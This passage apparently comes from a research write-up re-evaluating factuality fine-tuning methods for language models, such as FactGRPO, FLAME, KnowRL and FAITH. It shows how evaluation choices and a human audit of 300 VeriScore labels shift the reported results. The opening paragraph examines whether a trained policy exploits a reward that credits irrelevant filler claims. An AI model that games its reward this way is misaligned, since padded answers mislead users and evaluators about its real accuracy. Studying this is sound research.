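The reward clearly gives credit for filler, but it is less clear that the policy learned to produce more of it. Among the models that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the low end of that range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On Alpaca Fact, FactGRPO's precision fell more than the untrained model's, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The ablations by Chen and colleagues, who trained for much longer,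 are better evidence that a policy will exploit this weakness.

VeriScore has related problems with uninformative or repetitive claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it counted bare song titles as supported claims. In another biography, it gave credit twice for the statement that the subject was a community leader.

### Choices that move the scores more than training

FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO changed precision on biographies by at most 1.3 points. Changing how the evaluator scored the untrained model's answers had much larger effects:

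| Change to the evaluation | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision, biographies | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| Check claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision, biographies | 35.1 | 14.0 |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | F1@K, biographies | 44.2 | 33.1 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | 41.6 | 46.6 |

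Changing K shifts every model's score by roughly the same amount, so it has little effect on comparisons between models. An early version of FactGRPO scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than the untrained model at all five values of K tested. However, a lead this small can be statistically significant at one value of K and not at another. Chen and colleagues had already objected that K is a semi-arbitrary constant, and reported the number of supported claims instead.

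The source of evidence matters more because it changes the ranking. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was significant. The finding that training did not improve precision therefore depends partly on which evidence is used.

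Smaller scoring conventions affect the results too. An answer with no claims gets a precision of zero, which is why FAITH scores 10.1% on Alpaca Fact. Excluding such answers raises its score to 78.1%. Claim extraction is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times.

### An audit of 300 claims

To check VeriScore, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, but not the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of them were not really claims.

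The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50, so the task is difficult even for people. VeriScore gave the same label as the annotators on 84% of the claims they agreed on. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. If those rates applied to all claims, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to about 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators relied on the search results rather than their own knowledge, so the audit tests how well VeriScore judges claims against the evidence it retrieves. True claims for which the search found no evidence would raise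 the actual precision further.

The relevance filter made similar mistakes. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed. The drops in precision after filtering therefore overstate the amount of filler.

### Which published claims the study weakens

The common test can detect fairly small effects. A difference of 1.7 points was significant, so a gain of 10 or 20 points on biographies would have been obvious. But each method had only one run, on one 8-billion-parameter model, and most runs barely raised the reward they were meant to raise. On their own rewards, FLAME's answers scored slightly lower than the untrained model's, and KnowRL's scored about the same. FactGRPO's reward rose sharply, but only because the untrained model doesn't use the required format and so gets the penalty of −1. If training doesn't raise a reward, the test can't show whether a higher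 reward would make answers more accurate.

Some methods also faced conditions they weren't designed for. FLAME's factual training answers came from Llama 2 70B, not from the model being trained, and the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was already an assistant. That model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions before any further training, so KnowRL could do little to make it more cautious. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers within FAITH's scope because the FAITH paper presents a general method, but that paper defines the task as giving short answers. FAITH's collapse on biographies mainly shows that a model trained on short answers learns to write them.

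The study casts the most doubt on KnowRL's accuracy gain on SimpleQA, because KnowRL's own released model gave fewer correct answers than the original model. It also calls into question FLAME's claim to improve accuracy without reducing helpfulness, and the value of FAITH's PPO stage, which was small even in the published results. FactAlign's released model did show a gain, though a smaller one than published.

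FactGRPO's gains of about 20 points remain neither confirmed nor refuted. Settling this would take a full-length run that updates all the model's weights, and people to check a sample of the answers for accuracy and relevance. Amatya and colleagues did not test FactTune, Mask-DPO, APEFT, BALTO, Binary RAR or KLCF, so the evidence for those methods still comes mainly from their developers and from other groups that used them as baselines.
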